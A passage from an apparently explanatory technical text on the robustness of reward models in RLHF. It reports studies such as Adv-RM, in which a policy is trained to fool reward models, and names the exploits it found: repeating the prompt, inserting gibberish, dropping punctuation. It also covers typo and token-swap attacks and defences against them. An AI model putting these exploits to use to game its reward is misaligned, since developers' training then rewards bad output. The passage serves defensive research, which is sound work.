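| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Paraphrase training lowers accuracy on the original texts in every category and raises it on the rewritten texts in every category except safety. The lower benchmark score didn't make the reward model less useful. When Wu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 responses, or to choose responses for training a policy, a language model judge preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

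Tamber and colleagues found that similar training gave little protection against their attacks. The two results are compatible, because it is easier to score an average paraphrase consistently than to withstand a search for the worst one. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) similarly reports that when models judge a robot's behaviour against a written instruction, rewording the instruction can reverse the verdict, even if the model is accurate on average. Dedicated reward models were more consistent than general vision-language models.

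### Training a policy to expose the reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, a method that trains a policy to attack a reward model. It rewards the policy for responses that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. Human judges then compared the resulting pairs of responses. The table shows how often the target preferred the response that people considered worse, based on about 50 pairs per method.

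| Target reward model | Synonym replacement | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Adv-RM policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The trained attacker found a different weakness in each model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation. The attacks hardly transferred between models. The ordinary policy mostly kept writing good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore shows what a deliberate search can find, and ordinary RLHF may take much longer to find the same weaknesses.

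Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected examples, retrained the reward model, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. In RLHF on real preference data, policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In a separate test with a gold reward model, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial responses made the policy worse, possibly because they were too similar to one another.

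Tamber and colleagues obtained a smaller benefit without training an attacker. They trained a 3B reward model on a combination of typos, token swaps, shifted vectors and inserted sentences, which lowered its average accuracy only from 63.3% to 62.9%. The success rate of typo attacks fell from 93% to 63%, and that of gradient-guided swaps fell from 95% to 65%. Swaps that fit the context, which most resemble what a policy might write, still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%.

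They also trained 8B policies on 8B reward models with and without this adversarial training. The policies trained on the more robust reward models drifted less from the starting model. With the stronger penalty for drift, a language model judge preferred the responses of the policy trained on the moderately strengthened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and those of the policy trained on the ordinary one in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. A third reward model, with even stronger adversarial training, would have been ruled out by its loss on held-out comparisons, which was worse than the ordinary model's, yet its policy did about as well as the moderate model's.

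### Defences for an opponent that keeps learning

The guarantee from random masking assumes an original text with a limited number of changes. A policy has no original and can choose every word, so in the formula R equals T, every copy contains changed words, and the bound guarantees nothing. Averaging over masked copies might still reduce the effect of a few odd words, but a response's quality often depends on a few words too. With 60% of words hidden, most copies of a rental contract summary would lack the length of the notice period, so an error there would affect the average score less. In the earlier example with 64 responses, scoring 50 copies of each would also take almost six times as many operations as generating the responses.

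A classifier trained to detect known faults may work only until the policy develops new ones. If developers subtract the classifier's output from the reward, they also train the policy against the classifier. It is probably more useful outside the reward, where developers can use it to select responses for people to check or to help decide when to stop training.

Disagreement between reward models also works better as a way to find bad examples than as a penalty. In Bukharin and colleagues' test with a gold reward model, disagreement barely correlated with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05) but correlated strongly and negatively on the attacker's responses (−0.70). Penalizing disagreement throughout training would mostly add noise until the policy began producing responses unlike those the reward models were trained on.

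Adversarial training suits RLHF best when its examples come from a policy trained to raise the score, for the same reason that a distilled reward model needs fresh hard negatives. Fixed sets of typos and inserted sentences are still worth including, since they require no attacker and improved the final policies. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns against having the policy and reward model learn against each other continuously, because the policy's target then keeps changing, which makes training unstable. Bukharin and colleagues instead work in rounds, keeping the reward model fixed while each policy trains.

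Even then, a reward model's success against one attacker is weak evidence that it will withstand the next. Adv-RM also misses any fault that its two reward models share, and finding those faults still requires comparisons by people or by a judge with different weaknesses.
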